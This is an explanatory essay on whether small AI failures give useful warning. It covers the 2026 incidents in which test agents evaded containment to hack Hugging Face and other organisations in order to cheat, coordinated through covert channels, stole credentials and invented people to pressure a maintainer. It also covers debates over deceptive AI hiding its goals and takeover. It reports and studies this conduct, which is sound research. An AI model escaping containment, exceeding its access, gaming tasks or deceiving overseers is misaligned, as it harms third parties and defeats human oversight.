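A developer who sees a model misbehave usually trains it not to. The training may remove the tendency, or it may teach the model to avoid the behaviour only in situations like those in training. Both outcomes look the same on tests that resemble the training. Suppose a model deceives users in 100 of 1,000 test conversations before safety training and in five afterwards. Deception in real use should also fall by about 95 per cent if the training removed the cause, but deception in other situations might not change if the model only learned what the test conversations look like.

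MacDiarmid's team found that after standard safety training on chat conversations, their model behaved well in tests that resembled chat but still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. Anthropic tries not to reward or penalise a model for the reasoning it writes down before acting, because that could teach the model to hide its real reasoning. In spring 2026 the company found that it had accidentally rewarded or penalised this written reasoning in a fraction of its training runs.

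Models can also behave differently when they recognise a test, so a low failure rate may partly reflect how easy the tests are to recognise. Researchers can reduce this problem by making tests more realistic, keeping some of them out of training, and examining activity inside the model, but each method is imperfect.

Both problems weaken the argument that people will notice small failures and fix them. Small failures are useful warnings only while they are visible, and the easiest repairs may hide them. If so, a falling count of small failures is ambiguous, as BP's injury rate was. However, the researchers in these experiments did find the hidden faults by testing the models in situations that the safety training had not covered.

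### The agent incidents of 2026

In the summer of 2026, AI agents taking cybersecurity tests entered the computer systems of outside organisations. OpenAI (2026) disclosed the first case on 21 July. Several of its models, including an unreleased research model, had been taking a hacking test in an environment that was supposed to keep them off the internet. They got around the controls and broke into Hugging Face, apparently because it might hold the test answers. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, obtained credentials and limited internal data, and copied four private code repositories. Hugging Face had detected the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July, before either company knew where it came from.

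The explanation in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) fits the common-cause claim well. The agents were trying to cheat. During training, the research model had probed the limits of its environment more and more often, and some of these attempts had been rewarded. In one case, an agent that had to recreate a piece of software obtained the original, copied it and received a high reward. Impossible tasks made the problem worse. The test had 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the incident, through a channel that OpenAI had not meant them to have. Some agents already had the correct answer but continued the attack because their reasoning referred to a further check on how they had found it. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the extra intrusion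 gained them nothing.

OpenAI also had several warnings:

- In late May, an internal team noticed an agent using the improvised channel and some forbidden internet access.
- On 27 June, a security alert led staff to the test, and the on-call team advised that it did not need to stop.
- On 4 July, the agents' activity crashed a shared service. OpenAI removed their access, blocked the weaknesses it knew about and resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July.
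- By 8 July, agents had found new ways to communicate and to reach the internet.

This is very close to the "bandaid" that Shah worried about. The July repair closed particular openings but did nothing about the models' tendency to look for them. The leaders who handled the response did not yet know how much the agents were communicating, so they did not understand the problem well enough to fix it.

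OpenAI later went further. It isolated its test systems more strictly, and now requires automated monitoring of models' written reasoning in all training and testing where its most capable models use tools. After a severe alert, staff must pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. New training rewards models for reporting a broken task or stopping safely. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that OpenAI also committed to a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, and in late August its largest planned training run was still on hold. OpenAI calculated that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, although it had improved the monitoring with the incident in mind.

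Existing safeguards against misuse got in the way of responding to the accident. According to BTPM's *Why did OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models hack other companies?* (2026), Hugging Face first tried to use Anthropic's models to analyse the attack. The models refused because their safeguards against hacking did not distinguish studying an attack from launching one, so Hugging Face turned to a Chinese model instead.

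The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a different kind of incident during testing later in July. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 test runs, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents did not escape, because AISI had deliberately given them internet access. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer, who refused the code. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but said that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it. Some tasks had wrongly seemed impossible, but agents also misbehaved in runs where they had everything they needed. AISI has since tightened its controls on internet access, and is adding live monitoring and checks that each task is solvable.

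OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reported that Claude models had entered outside organisations' systems in three incidents across 141,006 test runs. The test instructions said that there was no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it open. In one incident, models took credentials and accessed several hundred rows of a company's live data. In another, a model published harmful software that 15 outside systems ran. The earliest incidents dated from April, and the two organisations that Anthropic had managed to contact had not noticed anything.

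Nobody died or was injured in any of these cases, but they are much more like the vapour releases at Texas City than the cut hands, because systems got past people's controls. A regulator looking for early evidence about loss of control would learn more from ten such incidents than from thousands of crashes caused by misread sensors.

In July, Anthropic thought the incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had apparently mistaken the real internet for part of a simulation. It was cautiously encouraged that its newest model had stopped when it recognised a real target. After a longer study, Anthropic (2026) concluded that the models had tended to dismiss good evidence that the systems were real, and had been willing to risk harm to finish a task. When researchers reran the newest model from points in the same record, it usually continued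 the attack, so it may have stopped the first time by chance. The study also found a fourth incident, from January, but a wider search of about 481 million records found no others as serious.

Anthropic had seen both faults before in milder forms. One model, for example, had found excuses for price-fixing in a simulated business after earlier calling the practice unethical. This strongly supports the first part of Shah's claim, since smaller failures of the same kind appeared first and the company noticed them. But its checks before release did not show that the faults had become this severe, and the company found no single root cause.

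Anthropic began some of its repairs before the incidents became known. In April it froze changes to its training environments for about a month and found problems in more than 10 per cent of them, including many that allowed cheating. Human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms. After the incidents, the company added several layers of containment and live monitoring, and paused its riskier training for several weeks. These measures target causes as well as symptoms. Anthropic believes its earlier work on cheating prevented worse incidents, though it can't observe what would have happened without that work.

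The best available test of the repairs is a simulated copy of one incident. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80 per cent of attempts, while two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so in about 30 per cent. The newer models did so only after writing, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so the figures do not establish how often they would take such actions against a real company.

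## The argument that the first dangerous system allows no second try

Anthropic's researchers could rerun their simulated break-in as often as they liked, because no real company was at risk. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the organisation now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), thinks people will have no such chance with the first AI able to kill everyone. If its makers have made a serious mistake, he argues, nobody will survive to correct it. He calls running such a system for the first time the "first critical try".

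He set out the argument in *AGI Ruin*, a 2022 essay of some forty numbered points. ("AGI" stands for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work.) The points that matter here reduce to four premises and a conclusion:

1. Some AI system will be able to kill everyone.
2. If that system is misaligned, it will kill everyone.
3. Researchers can test their safety methods only on systems below that level of ability.
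4. Some alignment problems first appear at or above that level.
5. Therefore, success with weaker systems does not show that the same methods will work on the dangerous one.

If he is right, a long record without mass deaths would be poor evidence about the risk of extinction, because it would come entirely from systems too weak to kill everyone.

### Why the dangerous system might be different

Yudkowsky thinks that human ability sets no upper limit on AI. His example is AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that surpassed everything people knew about the board game Go after about a day of playing against itself. He imagines a system far beyond human ability that emails orders to laboratories and persuades somebody to combine the products without knowing who is asking. In this way it builds microscopic machines that spread through the air and kill everyone at the same moment. Nobody has built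 anything like those machines, so the story is speculative, but it does address Sienicki and Sienicki's point that anyone who predicts extinction must explain what happens to the survivors.

In his account, pursuing a goal other than human welfare is enough to make the system deadly, even without malice, because people use materials and energy that it could use, and they might switch it off. Nate Soares, MIRI's president, told the podcast Clearer Thinking that if AI systems do not care about people and use the world's resources for their own ends, "we tend to die as a side effect".

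This premise depends on using "misaligned" in a strong sense. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith points out in *Giving AIs safe motivations* (2025) that faulty training might produce a system that lies or cheats but would not try to take over the world as soon as it could. Anthropic's reward-seeking model, which showed no sign of self-preservation, may be an example. Yudkowsky's premise is most convincing for a system with lasting goals that need a lot of resources and leave no place for people.

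The claim about testing follows from how developers train AI. They can train a model by scoring its actions when the worst result is a rude answer or a deleted file, but they cannot correct a model after it has killed everyone. They therefore have to train it while it is too weak to do that, and the good behaviour then has to carry over to a much more capable system.

Yudkowsky gives several reasons why solving the problems of weaker systems might not prepare engineers for a dangerous one. One is that some problems appear only in more capable systems. For example, a model has to be fairly sophisticated before it can behave well in order to mislead the people who train it. He guesses that around half of the alignment problems of superintelligence would appear later than this kind of deception, so engineers who had solved every problem they saw before it appeared would still have about half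 left.

Another reason is that a weak system does not face some of the choices a strong one does. An AI cannot seriously consider overthrowing its makers until it has a real chance of succeeding. Yudkowsky accepts that researchers could try to provoke such problems early, in the laboratory. But they would have to foresee the right problems, reproduce them faithfully, and find solutions that still worked on the real problems.

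He also expected AI to improve in sharp jumps, so that many problems would arrive together. He compared this with human evolution, which shaped people to leave as many descendants as possible. People's drives served that end well enough for tens of thousands of years, but then technology, including contraception, advanced rapidly and the drives stopped serving it.

### Before and after

Yudkowsky and Soares restated the argument in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They use "Before" for the time when an AI is too weak to kill everyone or resist correction, and "After" for the time when one or more superintelligences could kill everyone. In *A Closer Look at Before and After*, part of the book's online supplement, they say that engineers must align the AI Before, and that the alignment must then hold After, in conditions where nobody has been able to test it thoroughly.

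Their main illustration is a co-worker called Bob, whom you are thinking of making dictator of your country. You could first test whether he abuses power by making him mock dictator of your town. But the townspeople are watching him, and they can beat him up or refuse him the job. Even if he behaves well there, he might send the army to "oversee" the next election once he commands it.

One response is to fool the AI into thinking it could take over and see what it does. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that an AI researchers can fool is weaker than the one that matters. Being told that you have a weapon is also different from building one and understanding it in detail. The newer Anthropic models that recognised they were in a simulation show a related difficulty.

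Researchers could instead study the AI's internal workings and predict what it would do with a real opportunity. Yudkowsky and Soares accept this, but say that the prediction would rest on an untested theory of how AI minds change as they become more capable. They compare it with Newton's physics, which made accurate predictions for centuries but fails near the speed of light. A small unexplained drift in Mercury's orbit was one of the few early signs of trouble. If aliens had offered humanity great wealth for making an interstellar delivery, but threatened to destroy it if the delivery failed, a regulator would have had to refuse because of Mercury's orbit, despite centuries of successful predictions.

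Steven Adler argues in his review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that there might be no second chance, because a misaligned superintelligence could escape its developers' computers and spread across the internet like a virus, after which nobody could unplug it.

Failures of this kind are easy to produce on a small scale. *IABIED Book Review* (2026) describes a 2022 experiment with a video game called CoinRun, in which researchers rewarded an AI for collecting a coin that was always at the end of the level. When they moved the coin, the AI still ran to the end and usually missed the coin. It had learned a goal that matched the intended one only in training. The researchers fixed this by putting the coin in random places during training, which they could do because they controlled the game and nothing bad happened when the AI failed. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that nobody could do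 the equivalent for a superintelligence with a real chance of taking over.

### A bar of a billion deaths

Yudkowsky's standard for success is far lower than any in law or company policy. In the MIRI essay he wrote that he would accept a powerful AI that carried out one decisive engineering task with less than a 50 per cent chance of killing more than a billion people. By a decisive task he means one that stops anybody else from building an AI that destroys the world. Extending HSE's limit for chemical works to a billion deaths, by the same formula as before, would allow such an accident about once in 100 billion years.

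He was answering people who thought he wanted a mathematical proof of safety or an AI with perfect values, not proposing a limit for governments to set. He regards fewer deaths and smaller chances of them as a "luxury", and wrote that "if there are any survivors, you solved alignment".

Yudkowsky puts nearly all the difficulty at that point because of what he thinks a misaligned superintelligence would do. The damage from a faulty car or reactor depends on speed, weather, how many people are nearby and how quickly help arrives, so engineers can reduce the toll a little at a time. An AI that wanted the world's resources and had no concern for people would have no reason to stop at one billion deaths or at seven billion. It would leave anyone alive only if somebody had given it some concern for people, or some limit on its actions, that still held when it became far more capable than its makers.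 Yudkowsky thinks nobody is on course to do that in time. Once somebody had, he guesses, getting the chance of killing a billion people below 5 per cent would take "only slightly more effort".

So on Yudkowsky's view, deaths avoided are a bad measure of progress. Suppose one company cuts the yearly deaths from its AI products from 1,000 to ten, while another makes no such improvement but finds a method that gives a superintelligence a one in five chance of sparing humanity. Yudkowsky could grant that the first company saves 990 lives a year. But by his measure it has made almost no progress toward a safe superintelligence, while the second has made most of the progress needed.

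The weak point is his guess about "slightly more effort", for which he offers no argument. The guess is reasonable if alignment is all or nothing. But systems might be partly aligned, following their makers' intentions in nearly every situation and going badly wrong in a few. In that case, getting from certain extinction to even odds might be fairly easy, and reducing the risk from there to one in a million might be the hard part, as it is in aviation. Work on rare failures would then matter much more than he allows.

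### Why a safe weak system is not enough

A developer could avoid the critical try by building only weak systems, but Yudkowsky argues that this would not stop others from building a dangerous one. He estimates that two years after the leading developer becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to as well, because computer chips are everywhere and researchers keep publishing better methods. If all the leading developers held back, they would only delay this, unless progress in both hardware and software stopped worldwide.

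He therefore thinks that somebody must use a powerful AI for a decisive task before the others catch up. His example is destroying all the world's GPUs, the chips that developers use to train AI. He doesn't recommend this, and uses it only to indicate roughly how powerful the AI would have to be. He argues that an AI able to do it could also kill everyone, so no system is both weak enough to be harmless and strong enough to remove the danger.

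On this argument, every company could meet a target such as "no AI accident with 60 or more deaths this decade" with well-behaved products while the time until somebody builds a lethal system kept running out. A stronger milestone, an enforceable worldwide halt, would count as progress on Yudkowsky's own terms because it would prevent the critical try altogether. The 2025 book asks for such a halt. According to Collier's review in the magazine Asterisk, *More Was Possible* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares want it to be illegal to own more than eight of the most powerful GPUs of 2024 without international monitoring. Companies were already using tens of thousands of GPUs for their largest training runs.

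### Christiano's replies

Paul Christiano, who founded the non-profit Alignment Research Center, replied to Yudkowsky's essay in June 2022 with *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*. He agreed with Yudkowsky that people must get alignment right on the first critical try, that powerful AI systems have a good chance of deliberately and irreversibly disempowering humanity, and that they might do so in an abrupt coup. He also doubted that many projects meant to help with alignment address its main difficulties.

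Christiano concedes that companies will probably be able to build valuable AI products without solving alignment. People usually solve engineering problems because failures force them to; a builder whose bridges keep falling down, for example, goes out of business. But an AI assistant that mostly does what its users want will sell, so commercial pressure to solve alignment may end long before anyone knows how to align a superintelligence. He also said that when people think about AI accidents, they drift towards ones that sound less like science fiction and are much less likely to be existential. A company could therefore meet a target for preventing mass deaths in the same way it makes a good product, without knowing how to align a superintelligence.

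Christiano accepts that there is only one critical try. His main objection is that researchers can still learn useful things before any system is dangerous. They can build small models of alignment failures, try to understand what happens inside a network, and work on open theoretical questions. He thought the lack of a second try made the problem much harder for institutions, because nothing forces them to solve it in time, but did not make the science much harder.

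He also rejected the idea of a sudden leap from weak systems to lethal ones. In every method of building AI that he could foresee, developers keep training their systems as ability rises, so each step is small. Yudkowsky worried that an AI might hide its abilities while waiting for its chance. Christiano replied that training constantly rewards impressive results and so selects against systems that hold back. He expected that before any AI could design molecular machines, people would have seen one do something slightly less impressive.

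This reply covers hidden abilities better than hidden motives, because a system could do impressive work at every stage and still have goals of its own. Christiano himself accepted that, beyond some level of ability, systems with a very wide range of motives would behave well in training because doing so would preserve their influence. At that level, good behaviour in training would not show a system's motives.

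He thought Yudkowsky's point about late problems was misleading when applied to deception. He argued that researchers can study in advance how an AI might fake good behaviour. If they fail to solve that problem, everyone dies whatever other problems there are, and if they solve it, they can observe the others. So even though unsolved deception would hide the other problems, this adds little to the danger. This is a good answer for problems that appear while people can still correct them, but not for a problem that appears only when an AI can already take over.

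Christiano also expected other capable AI systems to exist by the time one could overpower humanity with molecular machines. He thought these would already have either killed people in "more boring ways" or radically advanced human research. He also saw no need for one decisive task, because well-aligned systems of moderate ability could speed up alignment research, demonstrate the danger convincingly, and use up the opportunities that a misaligned AI might otherwise exploit to grow. He thought people could check much of this work, since checking an idea is usually far easier than having it.

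He said that he mostly stated his disagreements without arguing for them, so they are the judgement of an experienced researcher and prove little by themselves. The experiments on deliberately created faults have since supported one of his claims, that researchers can study such problems in models that pose no danger.

### Does gradual progress give more tries?

Many reviewers of the book raised the same objection. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who works on alignment at OpenAI, wrote in *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) that its view was too "binary". Because AI ability has grown quickly but continuously, and different skills pass the human level at different times, he expected no single moment that divides Before from After. He expected increasingly large accidents long before any AI could kill everyone, and thought developers would learn from them. He also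 complained that the view was "anti-empirical", because Yudkowsky and Soares could dismiss any success with present systems as evidence from Before.

Yudkowsky replied that Before is the period when people can observe their failures and learn from them, and After is when failure kills them. He is right that safety methods must work in both periods even if the transition is smooth, just as a bridge loaded one kilogram at a time still reaches the load at which it falls.

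But gradual progress does reduce the difference between the systems developers can study and the first dangerous one. A system with 95 per cent of the ability needed for a takeover is a closer model of the dangerous one than a system with 10 per cent. Another participant in the discussion observed that a machine built in America usually works in Australia, so a change of conditions does not by itself make failure likely.

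Another comment on Barak's review explained how this advantage could disappear. Suppose that, on an imaginary ability scale of 100, AI systems with hidden goals become able to conceal them reliably at 40 and to take over at 80. Researchers could then catch and study deceptive systems only below 40, and those might be unusual because they were bad at hiding. Developers could release dozens of models between 40 and 80, each a small step beyond the last, without seeing anything wrong.

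Barak found this very unlikely, because it requires AI systems to hide their intentions perfectly while they still make mistakes at everything else. A rough calculation supports him. A system that hid successfully 99 per cent of the time would have about a 1 in 23,000 chance of getting through 1,000 independent occasions without being noticed. He also doubted that one generation of models would patiently wait for a later generation to take over. But waiting takes less skill than hiding an active plot. A system that does its work well and attempts nothing until it is sure to win leaves very little to catch, so it might not face the 1,000 chances of exposure that the calculation assumes.

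An AI might also attempt a takeover with only a 10 per cent chance of success, if it expected more capable rivals to replace it. People would then see a failed attempt before a successful one, though the warning would help only if they responded to it. Barak conceded that developers might explain such failures away, and wrote that humanity would then have had "many shots and missed them all".

In a related criticism, Clara Collier argued that the claim that humanity gets only one shot depends on a "fast takeoff", in which AI passes quickly from below human level to far above it, and that the book barely defends this assumption. Yudkowsky once predicted that AI would spend almost no time between the intellect of a village idiot and Einstein's, but it has spent years there. Collier reports that Yudkowsky, replying to a draft of her review, said his arguments do not depend on a fast takeoff.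 Both have a point. Nobody can learn from a fatal failure, however fast AI progresses. But Yudkowsky also needs it to be nearly certain that studying earlier systems will teach people too little, and that is much less certain if progress is slow.

Will MacAskill, a philosopher who had criticised the book, pressed the same point in an exchange that followed *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Rob Bensinger of MIRI. Bensinger had said that the book considers present safety work insufficient, which is a weaker claim than calling it irrelevant. MacAskill asked how anyone could be so confident of that, given that future researchers may have help from very capable AI and may gain time by tightly controlling untrustworthy systems. He put the chance of an AI takeover between 1 and 40 per cent, and wanted people to pursue many modest improvements at once. Another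 participant asked instead why anyone should be confident that present work will be enough.

Success with weak systems does not prove safety if there is reasonable doubt about whether the methods will carry over to more capable ones. The before-and-after argument supports this conclusion well. But Yudkowsky and Soares also claim that almost any superintelligence built with present methods will kill everyone, and for that they need to show that the methods will almost certainly fail. This stronger claim depends on their further view that people have very little control over which goals an AI acquires.

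*Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, by Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, objects that the book's theory makes no testable predictions and compares it to theology. 80,000 Hours lists the essay among the critiques in *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?* *IABIED Book Review* also describes a critic who thinks that comparisons with rockets and reactors mislead. Swapping two parts of a rocket destroys it, but engineers can often swap neighbouring layers of a neural network with little effect, and larger networks are often more robust. That is a fair point about whether a network keeps working, but it is less relevant to which goal the network works towards, since the CoinRun program worked well but went to the wrong place.

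Even worried researchers find the behavior of current models somewhat reassuring. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), adapted from a document for Anthropic's staff, judges most current language models "pretty well aligned" but still considers alignment unsolved.

### Can people avoid a critical try?

In *On first critical tries in AI alignment* (2024), Carlsmith notes that having only one try is not alarming in itself. Drinking from a new bottle of water is a first critical try, since you could not learn from a fatal poisoning, but the water is almost certainly safe. People have also succeeded at hard things the first time, as when astronauts landed on the Moon after engineers had learned enough from less dangerous flights and tests. The worrying claim is that nothing less dangerous resembles a superintelligence closely enough to learn from.

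He then asks whether there has to be a moment when AI could take over. He distinguishes four situations:

- One AI system could take over by itself.
- A group of systems could take over if they coordinated.
- Many systems could disempower humanity without coordinating, if they all sought power within a short period.
- Many systems could do the same over a long period.

Carlsmith thinks people should try to prevent the first situation by keeping the rest of the world strong enough to resist any single system. But this would probably require other powerful AI systems, which together might be able to take over. Preventing them from communicating secretly would help, but they could still all seize the same opportunity, such as a war. Power-seeking spread over years is easier to handle, because people have time to deal with one system before the next one acts.

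Yudkowsky and Soares reply that having superintelligences police one another is also something people must get right the first time. That is true, but the scheme would fail only if several systems went wrong together, whereas in Yudkowsky's original story one is enough. How much safer that is depends on whether the systems share a fault. Copies of one model, or models trained in the same flawed way, might well fail together.

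In his 2025 essay, Carlsmith calls the central problem "generalization without room for mistakes" and lists what makes it hard for AI in particular. Researchers may be unable to tell whether an AI has behaved well on a complicated task, and even when they can tell, they may be unable to make it behave well. They can't create some of the situations it will later face. It may be working against their tests, and they don't understand its internal processes. As AIs become more capable, fewer tests are safe to run, because even talking to a sufficiently persuasive AI could be dangerous.

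He is still more hopeful than Yudkowsky. AI researchers can experiment on models much faster and more extensively than psychologists can on people. They can give a model an enormous number of prompts, change one detail at a time, and see what happens after each change in its training. He also points out that every later, more capable system brings a new critical try. Getting the first one right would be useful evidence about the method, and the resulting AI could help with the next.

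### What would count against each premise

Most people in this debate accept that some future AI could kill everyone or take control. Evidence against this would include AI progress levelling off, or exercises in which defenders with ordinary AI tools repeatedly held out against much more capable attackers. According to Lawfare, a publication on law and security, one of the questions the book leaves open is whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity.

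The premise that a misaligned system would use that ability is weaker than it looks, because a system can be misaligned in small ways. The premise would be less plausible if known faults stayed narrow as models became more capable, even when the models believed they had a real chance to gain power. Evidence for it would include cheating models increasingly seeking resources, copying themselves or resisting correction for purposes that outlasted their tasks. The reward-hacking experiments have not clearly shown such purposes so far.

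These two premises explain why a failure could be final, but the concern that success with weaker systems might mislead depends on the claims about testing and about problems that appear late.

Researchers could weaken the claim about testing if they learned to read a model's goals from its internal activity, because they could then examine a dangerous system without letting it act. Their predictions of how models would behave in entirely new situations would have to be right again and again as the models changed. When Barak asked what evidence would change his critics' minds, one suggested complete human understanding of GPT-2 Small, a 2019 language model that is tiny by current standards. The same critic also suggested near-zero failure on safety tests that models are already capable of passing, including never deleting a user's code and never lying in their written reasoning. Both would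 have made the optimists' plans more believable to that critic without settling the matter.

The argument depends mostly on the claim that some problems first appear at the dangerous level, and this is where Christiano, Barak and Collier disagree most with Yudkowsky. They would be right to expect useful warning if every serious problem in each new generation of models had already appeared in milder form in the one before, and if repairs kept working without new patches. Yudkowsky would be right if new kinds of failure kept appearing, or old ones kept returning after repairs. The hacking incidents of 2026 partly support each side. Anthropic had seen milder forms of both faults beforehand, as Barak would expect, but its checks before release did not show how severe they had become.

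Even a perfect safety record would cover only a few generations. If safety methods carried over successfully to five new generations in a row, the exact version of the 3/n rule would exclude, with 95 per cent confidence, a failure rate above about 45 per cent per generation. That would only just meet Yudkowsky's bar of 50 per cent. The calculation also assumes that the step to a system able to kill everyone is like the five before it, which Yudkowsky denies.

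## Whether preventing smaller disasters could make extinction more likely

People can learn only from AI disasters that leave survivors. Some philosophers and AI safety researchers have therefore asked whether preventing smaller disasters could make extinction more likely. A disaster that killed thousands might frighten governments into halting AI development in time to prevent extinction. A safety measure might only postpone a failure until AI was powerful enough to do far more damage. A good safety record might also persuade people to trust AI systems in untested situations.

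### Disasters as warnings

A warning shot is an AI-caused event that people survive and that makes them take larger AI risks more seriously. The 2025 paper *AI Survival Stories*, by the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, describes how preventing one might lead to extinction. In its story, a developer builds an AI system in 2030 that could destroy a small city, but a safety technology stops it. Because the city survives, no government intervenes, and companies go on building more powerful systems. In 2040 one of these gets past the old safety technology and destroys humanity.

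"AI Survival Stories" describes four main ways for humanity to survive. Scientists might never manage to build extremely powerful AI, or governments might ban it. If it is built, the systems might have no goal that leads them to destroy humanity, or people might reliably detect and disable the ones that do. A ban is hard to achieve because people disagree about whether AI is so dangerous, its benefits are tempting, and nobody wants to stop alone while rivals carry on. An accident could reduce the disagreement by providing evidence of the danger. It could also help governments act together by giving them something obvious to agree on, such as banning the ability that caused it.

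If each of the four has a 50 per cent chance of working when the ones before it have failed, the chance of destruction is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 6.25 per cent. Cappelen and colleagues count near-extinction and a complete loss of human autonomy as destruction too. The same calculation can be used to see when preventing accidents would backfire. Suppose that having fewer accidents lowers the chance of a ban from 50 to 40 per cent. The chance of destruction then rises to 7.5 per cent. But if the same safety work also raises the chance of detecting and disabling dangerous systems from 50 to 60 per cent, the chance of destruction falls to 6 per cent. Both changes are hypothetical, and nobody knows the real ones. Cappelen and colleagues concede that the harm from losing a warning is hard to estimate, and that for any particular accident it may be negligible compared with the harm the accident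 would do.

Their historical evidence is mixed. The Hindenburg disaster ended the development of airships, and Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima made reactors harder to build. But cars kill more than a million people a year and air pollution about seven million, and no government has banned cars or polluting machines in general. They also point out that none of these lessons has lasted close to a thousand years, and a ban on dangerous AI might have to last longer than that.

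### What makes a warning work

Small accidents are likely to happen but unlikely to lead to a ban, and an accident that would surely lead to one, such as the death of half of humanity, is much less likely to happen. Cappelen and colleagues add that for an accident to lead to a ban, AI must clearly be the cause, and it must not look as if a small change to the system would have prevented the accident. People will always be tempted to blame human error or to believe that the developer has fixed the fault.

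Researchers who want an international halt to AI development have drawn up a longer list of conditions. To lead to effective action, an event has to:

- happen early enough for people still to act;
- be vivid, and sudden enough for people to notice it as a single moment;
- surprise people, so that they reconsider what they believed;
- appear to be the result of AI;
- turn people against further AI development, and not towards more of it;
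- come when somebody already has a workable policy to offer.

A pandemic started with the help of AI would be vivid and sudden, but it might not turn the public against AI. Scientists still dispute where COVID-19 came from, and a virus designed with a chatbot's help might look no different from a natural one. The chatbot's provider might not have kept the conversations. Companies would also offer AI to help find a vaccine, so the public might end up wanting more AI.

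Cyberattacks show that people respond more to disruption in their own lives than to technical seriousness. In 2021 criminals attacked the business computers of Colonial Pipeline, which supplies fuel to the south-eastern United States. They never reached the pipeline's controls, but the company shut the pipeline down and drivers queued for petrol. A 2015 attack on Ukraine's power grid was technically more sophisticated and cut power to about 230,000 people, but only for a few hours, and it made little lasting impression elsewhere.

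Activists who campaign for a pause argue that people also need to know beforehand what an event would mean. Suppose the AI controlling the machines in intensive care units decides that its patients would suffer less if they were dead, and kills several thousand. One hospital blames a power cut and another blames a faulty software update. Families suspect murder. By the time investigators find the real cause, many people have settled on another explanation or stopped following the story, and some are arguing about whether the patients should have been on life support.

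These activists think hoping for a disaster is callous and also a poor plan. They argue that a disaster would help their cause only if they had already persuaded many people of the danger, which they would need to do anyway. They may be too pessimistic about how an unprepared public would respond, since the Colonial Pipeline attack drew in the White House without years of campaigning. But the drivers queuing for petrol wanted fuel, and it is much harder to get from a frightening event to a ban on a technology that the event did not obviously involve.

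### Why people might waste a warning

Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) give this difficulty as their main reason not to rely on warnings in *Will there be warning shots?*, part of the online supplement to their book. They think a superintelligence that turned on humanity would not make a clumsy attempt that people could survive. Any survivable disaster would therefore probably come from a much weaker AI, and the public might draw the wrong lesson from it. If a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, companies could say that the real danger was AI in the wrong hands, and that they must hurry to build a better AI to defend against pandemics. If the terrorist had tricked the AI into helping, companies could say that it had been too stupid to notice and that the solution was a smarter AI.

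Yudkowsky and Soares use COVID-19 as their historical example. Some biologists make viruses more dangerous in order to study them, and experts had worried for years about laboratory leaks. They think the mere possibility that a leak caused the pandemic should have been enough to end the riskiest work, which few scientists do and which has brought little benefit. In August 2025 they reported that this work was continuing largely without restriction around the world, although the US government seemed inclined to stop funding it.

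The example is strong because a ban on that research would have cost far less than a ban on advanced AI. However, the origin of COVID-19 is disputed, so the example shows that a disaster with an unclear cause may change little, but not what would happen after one with a clear cause.

Yudkowsky and Soares also give an example on the other side. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States overthrew the government of Iraq, which had little to do with the attacks, because some officials already wanted to and now had an excuse. Politicians could similarly use a minor AI disaster to ban superintelligence, but only if enough of them already wanted a ban.

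Competition could also make a warning less effective. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) models two developers who must each decide when to deploy an extremely powerful AI. The first to deploy takes the whole prize, but both suffer the same loss if the AI goes wrong.

Suppose that deploying costs $100 billion, that the AI has a 90 per cent chance of being safe, and that a catastrophe would cost each developer $1 trillion. A developer that deploys first pays $100 billion for a 90 per cent chance of the prize, and expects to lose another $100 billion from a catastrophe (10 per cent of $1 trillion). A developer that lets its rival go first gets no prize and has the same expected loss from a catastrophe. That loss therefore doesn't affect the choice, and going first is better whenever the prize is worth more than about $111 billion. Somebody who cared about both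 developers would count both of their expected losses, and would wait until the prize was worth about $333 billion.

Suppose a smaller disaster convinces both developers that a catastrophe would cost twice as much. Someone who cared about both developers would now wait until the prize reached $556 billion, but each developer would still go ahead once it reached $111 billion. If each believes it is more careful than its rival, the disaster speeds up the race, because letting the rival go first now looks more dangerous.

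This result depends on the rival going ahead regardless, and on the disaster changing only the developers' view of how bad a catastrophe would be. A disaster might also make them doubt that their AI is safe. If they lowered their estimate of the chance that it is safe from 90 to 50 per cent, each would wait if the prize were $200 billion, so the warning would slow them somewhat. Tan also notes a 2025 model by researchers at RAND in which both sides can hold back if neither has started racing and the harm from a catastrophe is greater than the advantage of going first.

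In Tan's model, a warning shot works if it leads governments to change what developers stand to gain or lose. Governments could require each developer to post a deposit that it loses if it deploys without an independent safety certificate, or they could guarantee the loser of the race a share of the prize. In the example above, guaranteeing the loser one-third of the prize, or $333 billion, would be enough to make each developer wait.

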